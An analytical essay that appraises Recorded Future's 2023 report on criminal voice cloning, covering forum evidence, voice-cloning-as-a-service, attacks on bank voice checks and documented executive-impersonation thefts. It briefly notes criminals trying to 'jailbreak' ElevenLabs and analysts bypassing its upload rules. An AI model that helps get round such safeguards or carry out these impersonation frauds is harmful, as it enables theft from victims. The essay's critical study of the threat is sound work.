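# Recorded Future's 2023 report on voice cloning in fraud

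## The report, its authors and how they gathered evidence

Recorded Future's *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Do Crime* (2023) is a fifteen-page report on criminal uses of voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's speech. Insikt Group, the company's threat research division, published it on 18 May 2023. The analysts concluded that criminals were already using voice cloning, and that some had begun selling cloned audio to others. Cheap and simple tools let inexperienced English-speaking criminals attempt low-risk impersonation, and gave more capable ones a way into larger frauds. The analysts thought the technology worked best for single recordings made in advance, such as an extortion call or a fake message from a company director, and worked badly for long live conversations and languages other than English. Insikt Group called the outlook "bleak" unless the whole industry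 acted together, and thought that teaching employees and customers about the danger would help more in the short term than fighting the technology.

The report covers six kinds of abuse: bank fraud, disinformation, family emergency scams, the impersonation of executives, callback scams (in which a missed call lures the victim into ringing an expensive number) and AI music that infringes copyright. The music section is short and fits poorly with the rest, since it has no forum evidence and concerns record companies more than fraud victims. The analysts warned that a system trained on an artist's catalogue, citing Drake and The Weeknd, might produce songs close enough to existing ones to infringe copyright. They advised companies to watermark their recordings, audit AI-generated music and watch for copies online. They also referred to replicating the voice of "a copyrighted individual", a confused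 phrase because copyright protects works, not people.

### Recorded Future and its interest in the subject

Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, which is information about who might attack an organisation, how, and what it can do about it. Strada and Cimato (2025), in *Assessing the ROI of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sort this information into three levels. Tactical intelligence is mainly data for machines to act on, such as the addresses of malicious servers. Operational intelligence gives network defenders details of particular attackers and their methods. Strategic intelligence gives executives a non-technical overview to help them decide where to spend money. The voice-cloning report is mostly strategic, with some operational detail about individual sellers.

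In May 2023 Recorded Future, based in Boston, had more than 1,600 businesses and government bodies as clients. By September 2024 it had over 1,900, including the governments of 45 countries, according to Mastercard (2024), which had just agreed to buy it from the investment firm Insight Partners for $2.65 billion. Insight Partners had reportedly held a controlling interest since 2019, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mastercard Completes Acquisition Of Threat Intelligence Firm Recorded Future*. Mastercard (2024) completed the purchase on 20 December 2024, and Mastercard (2026) still described Recorded Future as "a Mastercard company" in November 2026. Neither the client counts nor the sale shows who paid for the 2023 report.

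Under either owner, a seller of threat intelligence has a reason to want its buyers worried. Strada and Cimato explain that this incentive is stronger than in most trades because a prevented attack leaves nothing to count. They cite a survey in which 71% of security professionals had difficulty measuring the return on their threat intelligence. Clients who cannot easily check what the product saved them will probably base their decision to renew partly on how dangerous the world seems, and free public reports help to form that impression. In its outlook, Insikt Group advises that an organisation "must leverage AI" to defeat AI, and Recorded Future sells AI products.

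That is only a reason for care. The analysts reported much that makes the threat less alarming, including criminals who doubted the tools, buyers who complained about their purchases, and tasks the software could not do. These findings run against the company's commercial interest, so they deserve more weight than its call for an immediate industry-wide response.

### How an ordinary user cloned a voice in early 2023

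By early 2023, a person could clone a voice with a web browser and a recording of someone speaking. The user uploaded the recording, typed some text, and got back an audio file of that voice reading the text. Software that turns typed words into spoken audio is called text-to-speech, and voice cloning lets the user choose whose voice it produces.

Copying a voice had come to take less work. One established method is to take a speech model and train it further on recordings of the target, which is called fine-tuning. ElevenLabs (2023), a start-up that launched its test platform on 23 January 2023, announced a model that skipped this step. The model had already learned from large amounts of speech and used a new sample only as a pattern to match. The company said the sample had to be at least five seconds long. In an interview for *Synthetic Speech Startup ElevenLabs Raises $2M for AI Voices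 With Context-Relevant Emotion* (2023), ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said a few seconds would do, "though ideally a full minute". Insikt Group also used a figure of one minute. It is not hard to find a minute of speech from someone who posts videos of themselves online.

Text-to-speech voice cloning is easily confused with two related technologies. Voice-changing software alters a speaker's voice as they talk, making it sound deeper, older or otherwise different, but doesn't imitate a specific person. Real-time cloning converts a caller's live speech into a specific other person's voice quickly enough to hold a conversation. Insikt Group wrote in May 2023 that this was not yet possible. A fraudster using a text-to-speech tool therefore had to guess what the other person would ask, generate recorded answers in advance and play them during the call. Much of the report's analysis,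 and some of its advice, depends on this limitation.

The analysts built the report around ElevenLabs because it was "one of the most accessible, popular, and well-documented" platforms. The popularity was real, though very new. The company had around 500 users at its January launch, with some 5,000 people waiting, and by 20 June ElevenLabs (2023) was reporting over 1 million. It was well documented largely because people had abused it at once. Within days of the launch, users of the imageboard 4chan were making celebrities read out hateful texts, and the company soon limited cloning to paying customers. (Insikt Group dates this episode to January 2022, a year before the product existed. A later passage of the same report has the right year.)

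Many of the platforms the analysts looked at were free to anyone who registered, and paid plans rarely cost more than $5 a month, although some aimed at large companies cost more. In the Associated Press story *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy*, Lajka (2023) described how the agency used a free online model to imitate the actors Daniel Craig and Jennifer Lawrence in a few minutes. Insikt Group used ElevenLabs as its single case study and judged the custom voices of several rival tools to be clearly worse, so its findings about quality apply to ElevenLabs and not to voice cloning in general.

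### Four kinds of evidence

The report has no separate methods section, so readers have to infer the source of each claim from the text. Most of the original material comes from searches of Recorded Future's own collection of posts from dark web and special-access sources. These are forums, markets and closed chat groups that ordinary search engines do not reach or that require admission. The earliest post the analysts mention dates from 2015. Such posts are good evidence of what criminals ask for, advertise and complain about, but much weaker evidence of how much fraud takes place. Sellers exaggerate, beginners speculate, and someone with a method that works has little reason to describe it to competitors. The analysts themselves cautioned that praise for alternatives to ElevenLabs often came from people who were selling those alternatives or could not get an ElevenLabs account.

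A chart in the report tracks references to voice cloning on dark web sources from May 2020 to May 2023. The caption on Recorded Future's web summary describes a significant increase, but neither the summary nor the text of the report gives any counts, so the size of the increase is unclear. They also omit the total number of posts the company collected, and a growing collection would contain more references to almost any topic. Some of the increase may also have come from criminals sharing news stories about voice cloning.

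Insikt Group has said more about its evidence in other work. Recorded Future's *Bots for Stealing One-Time Passwords Simplify Fraud Schemes* (2022) opens with a list of its sources. A later study of deepfakes of public figures (Recorded Future, 2024) includes a methodology and a hand-labelled set of 82 examples from 38 countries. Outsiders could have judged the size of the voice-cloning trend if the 2023 report had given similar details about the posts it drew on.

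Coverage is a further difficulty for every company in the business. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023), a paper on judging which criminal communities matter, cites a comparison of two leading vendors' data on 22 attackers. The vendors' lists of technical warning signs barely overlapped. Forum posts are a different sort of data, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it is a reason to doubt that any one company's collection covers the whole underground.

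Insikt Group's analysts also tested ElevenLabs by uploading recordings of English-speaking celebrities, politicians and executives, against the platform's rules, and nothing stopped them. This is solid evidence that the safeguard failed when they tested it, but how often it failed is unknown because they gave neither the number of attempts nor their dates. They also did not play the results to listeners to see whether anyone was fooled. They compared ElevenLabs with its rivals even less rigorously, by listening to samples already online, and reported that the rivals sounded more robotic.

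The report relies on press accounts for its cases of actual fraud and for the demonstration that a cloned voice could get into a bank account. Such accounts can establish that a particular theft or test happened, when it happened and how much money was involved. They cannot show how common such cases are, because reporters choose the striking ones, and the claim that a voice on a past call was synthetic may rest on little more than the victim's impression. The passage on disinformation takes most of its examples from Lajka's Associated Press story: the doctored Joe Biden speech, the fake clips of Bill Gates, Emma Watson and Hillary Clinton, and a warning by the Berkeley professor Hany Farid that false audio could move share prices. The report and the story are therefore not independent sources on these points.

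The rest of the evidence consists of official warnings. Insikt Group quotes a US Federal Trade Commission blog post of 20 March 2023, according to which fraudsters "can use" deepfakes and voice clones for imposter scams, extortion and financial fraud. A regulator's warning is decent evidence that informed officials take a danger seriously, but the quoted passages describe what criminals could do and give no figures on actual cases.

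### The argument carried over from *I, Chatbot*

The claim that cheap AI tools help unskilled criminals came from Insikt Group's earlier work on ChatGPT. Recorded Future published that work as *I, Chatbot* on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after OpenAI released the chatbot. The analysts found about 1,582 references to criminals discussing or sharing code that ChatGPT had written, and got the chatbot to produce similar malicious code themselves. They concluded that the most immediate threat came from people with little technical knowledge, such as spammers, payment-card fraudsters and "script kiddies" (beginners who run other people's programs).

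The ChatGPT report acknowledged the weaknesses of its evidence. Most forum threads on ChatGPT and malware looked like speculation. Much of the code resembled what anyone could already download, and antivirus software would probably catch it. Some of the "ChatGPT malware" on sale was a scam aimed at buyers who could not tell good code from useless code. The voice-cloning report contains less scepticism about its sources and no comparable count.

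The report extends the argument about writing and code to speech, but the argument applies less well there. ChatGPT could write a fluent phishing email for a criminal with poor English, but a voice-cloning tool reads out whatever the user types, so the user still needs a convincing English script. Insikt Group found that criminals without good English were the most hesitant about voice cloning. A chatbot could write the script, and the analysts noted interest on forums in combining several AI tools, which they called the "convergence" of AI threats.

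Later research weakens the general version of the argument. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million forum and chat posts spanning over 15 years and found that generative AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier to cybercrime. Coding assistants mostly helped people who could already program, while beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts. The study did find disruption in bot farming, approach emails and some romance scams, which rely on automation and deception. Voice fraud is closer to these activities than to malware, so the study counts against *I, Chatbot* more than against its sequel. However, it focused on coding tools and does not settle the question for voice. It also found that criminals mostly adopted mainstream commercial products rather than tools built for crime, which fits Insikt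 Group's decision to study ElevenLabs.

### How the press received it

Security and business outlets covered the report within days, mostly by summarising it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Warn of Voice Cloning-as-a-Service* led with the sale of made-to-order cloned audio. It said the cheap cloning platforms were on the dark web, though most were ordinary public websites. Recorded Future declined to give the magazine anything beyond the report. Biometric Update's *Security vendor says fast action is needed now on deepfake voice* noted in its headline that the report came from a security vendor, and traced the report's title to the science-fiction writer Harlan Ellison, whose best-known story is "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream".

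Recorded Future promoted its findings in Australia with a press release on 22 May, the text of which is in KBI.Media's *Insikt Report*. Local coverage stayed close to the release, but Cyber Daily wrongly reported in *AI-based voice cloning is making scams even more effective* (2023) that the tools let even non-English speakers run simple impersonation scams, nearly the opposite of what Insikt Group had found.

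Alexander Leslie, an Insikt Group analyst who worked on the research, told The New Daily's *AI ‘deep fake’ voices take scams to unheard of levels* (2023) that "more Australians are falling victims of these elaborate schemes". The article puts losses to scams of every kind in 2022 at more than $500 million but gives no figure for voice cloning, and the report contains no Australian data. In Accounting Times' *AI-powered voice-cloning becomes scammers’ weapon of choice* (2023), Leslie said that financial services, retail, media and government services were struggling against smarter criminals, and that AI made it easier to spread complex scams widely and quickly. That last claim goes further than the report, in which the analysts stressed how much planning a high-impact voice fraud still required.

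## What criminals said about voice cloning and how they sold it

The oldest posts that Recorded Future's analysts found date from January 2015. They appeared on a minor fraud forum and were about software that disguises a caller's voice, not AI cloning.

Voice cloning first came up as a means of attack on 24 August 2019, in a thread on a leading Russian-language criminal forum. By September, criminals were discussing how to combine it with methods they already used: caller-ID spoofing, which puts a false number on the victim's screen; robocalls, which dial large numbers of people automatically; and vishing, or voice phishing, in which a caller talks someone into giving up money, information or access. Cloning remained an accessory to these methods until early 2022, when the analysts first found criminals discussing it as a tool that could be enough for a scam by itself.

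On 30 August 2019, the Wall Street Journal reported that criminals had stolen money from a British energy firm by imitating an executive's voice. The Russian-language thread came six days before that story, but the September discussions came after it, and the publicity may have partly prompted them. The analysts connected the early 2022 change with a global rise in interest in AI, which most people would date from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They cited no post for the change, and in one passage they dated the first abuse of ElevenLabs a year too early, so the early 2022 date may be a year too early as well.

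Insikt Group had covered some of this subject in an earlier Recorded Future report, *The Business of Fraud* (2021), subtitled "Deepfakes, Fraud's Next Frontier", which examined the period from August 2019 to January 2021. The analysts defined deepfakes to include synthetic audio, but nearly everything they found was visual. Forum users were at first mostly curious, or wanted to make nude images of women. Talk of fraud and advertisements for custom work increased in the spring and summer of 2020. One seller charged $20 per minute of face-swapped video if the buyer supplied at least 1,000 photographs of the target. Another taught face replacement for 1,500 roubles, also about $20, and a third asked $250 for a custom deepfake. Only one of the sellers the analysts described mentioned audio. A buyer with a high reputation offered up to $16,000, but that was also for video and photo work.

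The 2021 report concluded that criminals had begun to advertise services for getting past security checks, "specifically fake voices and facial recognition". The evidence for the claim about voices is much weaker than the evidence for the claim about faces. This fits the later timeline, in which criminals talked about cloned voices in 2019 but took years to make a business of them.

### Why criminals disagreed about it

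By 2023 criminals on these forums disagreed about whether voice cloning was useful, and their objections were practical. Those in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, had trouble getting paid accounts on the cloning platforms. Recorded Future gave no reason, but it was probably partly because Visa and Mastercard had stopped Russian-issued cards from working abroad in March 2022.

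Language was another obstacle. The tools did not improve a clumsy English script, and switching to another language offered little help because criminals also doubted that the tools could clone voices well in anything but English.

Criminals also worried about being caught. Platforms such as ElevenLabs claimed to hold enough data, including payment card details, to identify people who made malicious audio. The analysts thought this might be why criminals seldom posted samples of cloned voices, although they readily shared demonstrations of deepfake video and chatbots. It may also be that few of them had made anything worth showing. The posts aren't enough to tell whether skilled people were keeping quiet or were scarce.

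### Voice-cloning-as-a-service

According to the analysts, these difficulties led to the rise of voice-cloning-as-a-service (VCaaS), in which specialists make cloned audio to order for other criminals. Suppose a Russian-speaking fraudster wants a recorded message in the voice of an American company director. The fraudster can easily find recordings of the director, but can't pay for an account on a good platform or doesn't want a traceable card attached to it. Even with an account, they would have to write something the director might say, then judge by ear, in a foreign language, whether the result sounded right. A specialist who already has an account and good English can make the audio for them. The buyer then never uses the platform, and the specialist takes most of the risk of being identified. This explanation is plausible, but the analysts quoted no buyer who gave these reasons.

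The only price in the report for a specialist's work is "$1,000 or more". Paid plans on the cloning platforms rarely cost over $5 a month, and a buyer who wanted a single recording needed only one month, so the specialist was charging about 200 times the price of the software. Some of the difference paid for English, anonymity and the labour of getting a convincing result. Some of it may have depended on buyers not knowing how cheap the software was. The figure comes from sellers whose customers complained about the price, so it may be higher than the usual rate.

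Criminals can't sue a bad supplier, so many forums run their own arbitration, in which staff rule on buyers' complaints. Forums had banned several VCaaS sellers while such cases were still open, after customers complained that the audio quality was too poor for the price. The report does not include the outcomes of these cases.

These disputes are the report's best evidence that a trade existed, because anyone can post an advertisement, but a complaint about quality normally means that somebody paid and received something. They are also evidence that the product was disappointing, which weakens the idea that specialists were giving unskilled people powerful new abilities. But "several" banned sellers is a small number, and satisfied customers have no reason to open a case.

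### What happened when ElevenLabs restricted cloning

After 4chan users abused its platform in January 2023, ElevenLabs allowed only paying customers to upload voices. This hindered fraudsters because the payment card tied the account to a name, not because of the $5 fee.

Recorded Future's analysts then saw more offers of compromised paid ElevenLabs accounts on criminal forums. The increase follows from criminals' nervousness about the platform, because someone using a stolen account leaves behind another person's payment details, though the analysts called it paradoxical. VCaaS sellers also advertised more, and other criminals looked for ways to "jailbreak" ElevenLabs, meaning to get around its content restrictions. Many asked for a free or anonymous alternative, and developers met some of that demand with open-source software and with voice services run through Telegram and Discord.

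The analysts thought most of the substitutes were worse than ElevenLabs. They sounded more robotic, and those that ran entirely on Telegram were slow and awkward to use. ElevenLabs could clone voices in languages including Spanish, Portuguese, German, Polish and Hindi, while the alternatives mostly offered English, with a British accent by default. Some of the better commercial rivals cost more than ElevenLabs.

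Insikt Group still called the restriction a positive change, and the side effects don't contradict that, because a fraudster who must buy a stolen account, hire a specialist or accept a robotic voice is worse off than one with free access to the best tool. The public clips also changed from mostly hateful to mostly comic, and users on 4chan and Reddit accused the company of "killing their fun". But the size of the benefit is unknown, because the analysts didn't count the stolen accounts or the new advertisements and couldn't count the people who gave up.

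### Whether more talk means more crime

Criminals may mention voice cloning more often because more of them are using it, but they may also be sharing news stories, repeating the same advertisement on several forums, or trying to cheat one another. Repeated posts alone can reverse an apparent trend. According to Recorded Future's *Annual Payment Fraud Intelligence Report* for 2025, criminals posted 42% fewer images of stolen US cheques on Telegram that year, but the number of different cheques rose by 3%. The whole fall came from fewer reposts of old images. The 2023 chart of references to voice cloning is not corrected for repetition in this way.

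Percentages need the same caution. Group-IB's *Weaponized AI*, a white paper from another company that sells threat intelligence, reports that new dark web threads with AI terms in their titles rose by 371% between 2019 and 2025. The yearly counts show that the increase came in 2023, the first full year of ChatGPT, when the wider public was also discovering AI. There were 4,592 such threads in 2022 and 24,084 in 2023, and the total has stayed close to that level, with 23,621 in 2025.

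*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) measured how common some of this talk is, using 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Of these, 1,102 (0.30%) contained at least one of 32 AI-related expressions. The monthly rate rose about twentyfold after ChatGPT appeared. Most of the mentions came from a single community devoted to hacking, where they made up about 1% of the content. The researchers write that AI "saturates" such communities, which seems too strong for that share. The community concerned with attacking banks had three mentions in eight years, and the one on money laundering had five.

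Voice cloning barely appears in these figures. The word "deepfake" accounts for 218 of the 242 matches in the synthetic media category, leaving at most 24 for "voice cloning", "ElevenLabs" and every other term, including several image generators. This kind of search misses people who use ordinary words, such as someone asking how to "sound like" a relative, but it would have to miss a great many of them for voice cloning to be a major topic.

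Curiosity seems to drive some of the talk. In the study's communities on stolen card data, where AI seldom came up, posts mentioning it drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. In the hacking community, where people were used to the subject, AI posts drew no more comments than others.

Hughes and colleagues reached a similar result from a wider range of forums. They used software to sort 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025 into topics, and found that the topic covering voice cloning and text-to-speech stayed small and fairly stable. Their period overlaps with the last six months of Recorded Future's chart, which include the launch of ElevenLabs, so a large surge in criminal interest should have shown up. The sorting was rough, though. When the researchers checked six boards devoted to AI, they found that 43.7% of the threads had not been assigned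 to any topic, so the software may have missed some discussion of voices.

The researchers also read more than 3,000 threads themselves. Forum discussion of voice cloning and deepfake video as ways of deceiving people was mostly about reports in the security press. The researchers found no real discussion of anyone succeeding with voice fraud against businesses. The exception was romance scams. One user wrote in early 2025 that replying to targets with voice messages in a cloned voice helped win their trust, although others disputed how well cloning worked. The researchers also saw a clear increase in criminals cheating one another in the first half of 2026, much of it by people pretending to resell access to the AI model Claude.

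Both studies found that voice cloning is a minor subject on criminal forums, which gives little support to the impression of a boom. Neither can show that voice fraud is rare. Sundriyal and colleagues could not tell whether the near silence in the operational communities reflected a real lack of use, a delay, or the way fraudsters talk where outsiders can read them. Hughes and colleagues suspected that the serious activity belongs to professional groups who don't discuss it on open forums. If so, the people who talk about cloning there are mostly not the people making money from it, and forum posts are a poor guide to whether voice fraud is common or rare.

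### The market in 2025 and 2026

Recorded Future returned to the subject in its fraud report for 2025, writing that criminals "increasingly discussed" using generative AI for vishing with cloned voices, for call-centre scripts and for fake identity material. The claim takes up one sentence in a passage on fake online shops. The report counts 142 million stolen card records offered for sale, more than 10,500 shopping sites infected with card-stealing code and more than 3,600 merchant accounts set up for scams. It gives no figures for voice cloning, so readers cannot tell how much the discussion grew.

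More recently, Group-IB's investigators found voice tools on sale to criminals for $1,000 to $3,000, while ordinary voice-cloning services cost less than $10 a month. The price gap looks much as it did in 2023. Buyers then got an audio file, but the newer tools generate speech for incoming and outgoing calls or guide a human caller through the conversation.

Group-IB found one such system in June 2025, in a scam call centre run by English-speaking criminals who specialised in hijacking phone numbers. It transcribed the victim's speech live, and a language model analysed the conversation and suggested what the human caller should say next. The system could also produce synthetic speech for outgoing calls, and it tracked each staff member's performance. It was already in use, which fits the suspicion that professional groups are more advanced than what criminals post on open forums suggests.

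In April 2026, the email-security company Abnormal AI described a platform that replaces the human caller. It costs $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits, according to the company's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026). The attack starts with an email that gets the victim on the phone. An AI agent then works through a ten-part script while the victim is directed to a fake login page, which passes stolen details to the operator during the call. One person can run the whole scheme against customers of several cryptocurrency exchanges and email providers, without employing trained callers. Abnormal AI sells protection against the emails that begin these attacks, so it has an interest in making them sound dangerous, but its report gives a price and a list of functions, which are more specific than a trend in mentions.

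Insikt Group expected a trade in copies of particular people's voices, but the better-documented products of 2025 and 2026 mainly automate the work of making calls. Most of this is not voice cloning in the 2023 report's sense. A caller who claims to work for a cryptocurrency exchange can use any fluent voice, because the victim has never heard the exchange's staff speak. That also removes most of the obstacles criminals faced in 2023, since they don't need to record a target and the software supplies both the English and the conversation.

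## How the frauds work and how well they are documented

Insikt Group's report draws on press accounts of one journalist's experiment and two thefts. For the other frauds, it mostly describes what criminals could do.

### Getting past a bank's voice check

Some banks let customers prove who they are through voice authentication, in which software compares the caller's speech with a stored voiceprint. To get past this check, a criminal needs recordings of the customer and any other details the bank asks for. Recorded clips suit automated phone lines because the questions are the same few every time.

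The report's evidence is a test that the technology journalist Joseph Cox described in Vice on 23 February 2023. Cox recorded about five minutes of his own speech and uploaded it to ElevenLabs, which cloned his voice for free. He then rang the automated line at Lloyds Bank, where he had an account, typed in his date of birth and played a clip of the cloned voice saying "my voice is my password". This gave him access to his balances and a list of recent transactions.

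Cox found a weakness, but he tested it on himself, using clean recordings of his own voice, and moved no money. Insikt Group also left out details from his article. The bank's system rejected the clone several times before accepting it, and most of the other cloning services he tried had trouble with his British accent. Lloyds told him that it knew of no case in which someone had used a synthetic voice to defraud its customers, and that voice checks had greatly reduced fraud in its phone banking. Lloyds has an interest in defending its own product, but Insikt Group had no actual theft to cite as counterevidence. Its judgement that cloning "easily" defeats voice authentication is too strong, because it relies on one test that succeeded only after repeated failures.

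The analysts were more careful about the obstacles, noting that a live employee might ask something the caller had not prepared for, and that a PIN, a hardware key or a code sent by text message would make a cloned voice nearly useless by itself. The date of birth that Lloyds wanted is a much weaker barrier, since data breaches have exposed so many. The analysts also took lawsuits over voiceprints in California as a sign that banks might give up voice authentication, but those suits are about whether customers consented to the collection of their data, not security.

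### Impersonating executives

In executive impersonation, a criminal poses as a senior manager to get an employee to send money. The criminal needs to know who can approve payments, and must have a plausible reason for haste or secrecy and a bank account to receive the money. Recordings of the executive are often easy to find, because many company heads give interviews and speeches. The cloned voice makes a suspicious email seem confirmed. The scheme usually fails if the employee calls the real executive.

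The earlier of the two thefts in the report took place in March 2019. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone he believed was his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent the money. The fraudsters rang again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the firm, then a third time to ask for another payment. By then he was suspicious, because the reimbursement had not arrived and the call came from an Austrian number. He rang his real boss, and the impostor phoned while the two were talking, according to a Washington Post account that the Daily Herald ran as *An AI first*.

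Insikt Group got the outline and the amount right. The theft is well documented, since the insurer, Euler Hermes, covered the whole claim. The use of AI is much less certain. Nobody recorded the call, the insurer did not know what software the thieves had used, and investigators named no suspects. The victim recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his speech. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, cloned his own voice with a commercial product and thought the result sounded real. AI is therefore a reasonable guess, but a talented human mimic would have left the same evidence.

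In the other, far larger theft, Insikt Group wrote, criminals cloned a company director's voice in early 2020 and asked "a banking manager in Hong Kong" to authorise transfers of about $35 million. The victim did work in Hong Kong, but he was not a banker. Forbes, which uncovered the case in 2021, describes him as the Hong Kong branch manager of a Japanese company. It updated its article on 2 May 2023, sixteen days before Insikt Group published, after the Emirati government explained that the company was Japanese. Gizmodo's *Bank Robbers in the Middle East Reportedly ‘Cloned’ Someone’s Voice* wrongly placed the theft at a bank in the United Arab Emirates, probably because authorities there were leading the investigation.

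The details come from a US court filing of 13 October 2021, which OffshoreAlert's *United Arab Emirates* (2021) lists as a request for evidence from an American bank. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* quotes the central passage. On 15 January 2020 the manager took a call from someone who sounded like the director. He also received emails, apparently from the director and from a lawyer handling an acquisition, and a letter authorising the lawyer to act. The supposed lawyer then requested the $35 million. The familiar voice was only one part of the deception, but it helped make the forged correspondence believable.

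According to the filing, the Emirati investigation "revealed" that the fraudsters had used "deep voice" technology, but the quoted passage does not explain how investigators knew this. The Americans only had to trace about $416,000 that had reached two US bank accounts, so they had no reason to prove how anyone had produced the voice. The Emirati authorities had identified some of the defendants, who numbered at least 17, and may have had better evidence than an insurer's guess, but these reports include none of it.

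Insikt Group's remaining example is weak. In 2021, Vladimir Kuznetsov and Aleksei Stolyarov, Russian pranksters known as Vovan and Lexus, tricked British and Baltic politicians into video calls by posing as Leonid Volkov, an ally of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Officials blamed deepfake technology, but the pranksters denied using it, as the analysts acknowledged. The Verge reported the denial in *‘Deepfake’ that supposedly fooled European politicians was just a look-alike, say pranksters*. According to Vice, the pair attributed the likeness to make-up and lighting. They are not reliable witnesses, but the analysts offered nothing to contradict them. The hoax also involved no company executive and no payment. It is better evidence of how readily people blame AI for a good impersonation, which is also a reason for caution about the two thefts.

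### Relatives in trouble, missed calls and fake speeches

In a family emergency scam, the caller poses as a relative who urgently needs money, perhaps after an accident or an arrest. The criminal needs a phone number, some knowledge of the family and, for the AI version, a short recording of the relative. A familiar voice makes the story convincing when the victim is most panicked. The voice is needed only briefly, because an accomplice posing as a lawyer or police officer can do most of the talking. The scam fails if the victim reaches the real relative.

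Insikt Group wrote that scammers had already cloned relatives' voices for this purpose, but did not describe a specific case or give figures for losses. Such scams don't depend on AI, because people can mistake a crying stranger on a bad line for their grandchild.

In a callback scam, the fraudster may leave a voicemail about a cancelled subscription to make the victim ring an expensive number and wait on hold. The voicemail only has to sound like a company's automated phone line, so one of ElevenLabs' nine stock voices would do and no clone is needed. This is ordinary text-to-speech, which has only a small advantage over any other recorded message. The analysts cited no callback scam that had used it.

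Recordings to clone for disinformation are easy to find because the targets are public figures. In the doctored speech of January 2023, Joe Biden seemed to attack transgender people. The analysts doubted that the sound was good enough to convince most people, but thought the clip's popularity had encouraged others to misuse ElevenLabs. They also worried that fraudsters might fake a chief executive announcing poor profits, then buy the company's shares while the price was down. They had no example of this. A company could quickly deny such a recording, though perhaps not before some investors had sold.

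Insikt Group later collected better evidence on public figures. Recorded Future's *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024) covers 82 deepfakes from July 2023 to July 2024. Their most common purpose was promoting scams, with 22 cases (26.8%), just ahead of false statements meant to mislead the public. One audio clip, in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss electoral fraud, appeared two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023 and spread during the pre-election media blackout. It shows how a single recording can mislead people without a live conversation with them, although nobody can tell how many votes it changed.

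The 82 cases include video as well as audio, and the analysts chose them because they involved prominent people, many in countries with elections. The percentages therefore can't be applied to deepfakes in general, and the study has no count of victims. But it does describe a use that was missing from the 2023 report. In many of the scams, a fake minister or central banker recommended an investment on social media, so the fraudster didn't have to phone anyone or know anything about the victim.

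### The real-time limit and its end

The analysts preferred one-off recordings largely because voice cloning "cannot yet be done in real-time". In a live call, long pauses or prepared answers that did not fit the question would make many people suspicious.

A theft reported in Fortune (2021) fits this reasoning well. In February 2021 the finance chief of a pharmaceutical company heard a voicemail in which the chief executive seemed to ask for urgent funding for a verbal contract. An email from the chief executive's account repeated the request and added that he would be out of town and unreachable. The finance chief approved a $200,000 transfer. He or she couldn't ask a voicemail questions, and the email made calling the chief executive to check seem pointless. The victim spoke anonymously, however, so outsiders can't confirm the story.

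The two thefts in the report fit this limit much less well, because both victims spoke to the impostor by phone. If real-time cloning was still impossible in May 2023, the 2019 thieves must have prepared clips that suited the conversation, typed replies quickly enough to pass as live speech, or used a human mimic. The Wall Street Journal did not settle how they had responded to the victim's questions. Insikt Group did not discuss the problem, but either real-time cloning was more feasible than its report suggested, or the evidence of cloning in its main cases was weaker than the report suggested.

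In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, about a secret acquisition, according to The Star's *Ferrari narrowly dodges deepfake scam simulating deal-hungry CEO* (2024). In the call that followed, the impostor said he was using a different number because the matter was confidential, and discussed possible complications with China and a currency transaction. Fortune (2024) reported that the attempt failed when the executive asked a security question.

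The Ferrari call was a live conversation, but it does not prove which technique the caller used. A controlled demonstration is better evidence because the people running it know how they made the voice. In September 2025 NCC Group, a British security consultancy, reported that its researchers had used real-time voice cloning on live phone calls. The limit therefore no longer applied by that date, and criminals may have had the ability earlier.

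A Swiss case from January 2026 would have been very hard to carry out with prepared clips. Over two weeks, fraudsters phoned a businessman from the canton of Schwyz in what sounded like the voice of a trusted business partner, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake voice fraud dupes Swiss businessman into transferring millions*. He made transfers totalling several million Swiss francs to an account in Asia before anyone discovered the deception.

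### Losses and cases since the report

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from victims. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 complaints that cited AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud accounted for about 71% of those losses. The category closest to executive impersonation is business email compromise, in which criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a payment.

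| Type of crime in 2025 | Losses citing AI | All reported losses | Share citing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30.3 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | $19.0 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All crime types | $893.3 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

None of these rows covers only cloned voices. AI may have written the email in a business fraud, or produced the fake profile in a romance scam. The closest figure is the just over $5 million that victims claimed to have lost in "distress" scams, the FBI's term for family emergency scams, but the FBI's wording leaves it unclear whether every case involved a suspected clone. If they all did, distress scams using cloned voices made up about 0.6% of the losses in complaints that cited AI.

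The true figures could be higher or lower. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud never realise that AI played a part, while other victims may blame AI when the impostor didn't use it. Only 135 complaints of business email compromise cited AI, so one large theft could change the total losses considerably. The figures for victims over 60 have no AI entries for 2023 or 2024, so it's impossible to tell from them whether the problem is growing.

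Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that voice phishing, or vishing, was behind 11% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. The callers did not necessarily use cloned voices, because a help desk that has never heard the real employee cannot recognize a wrong voice.

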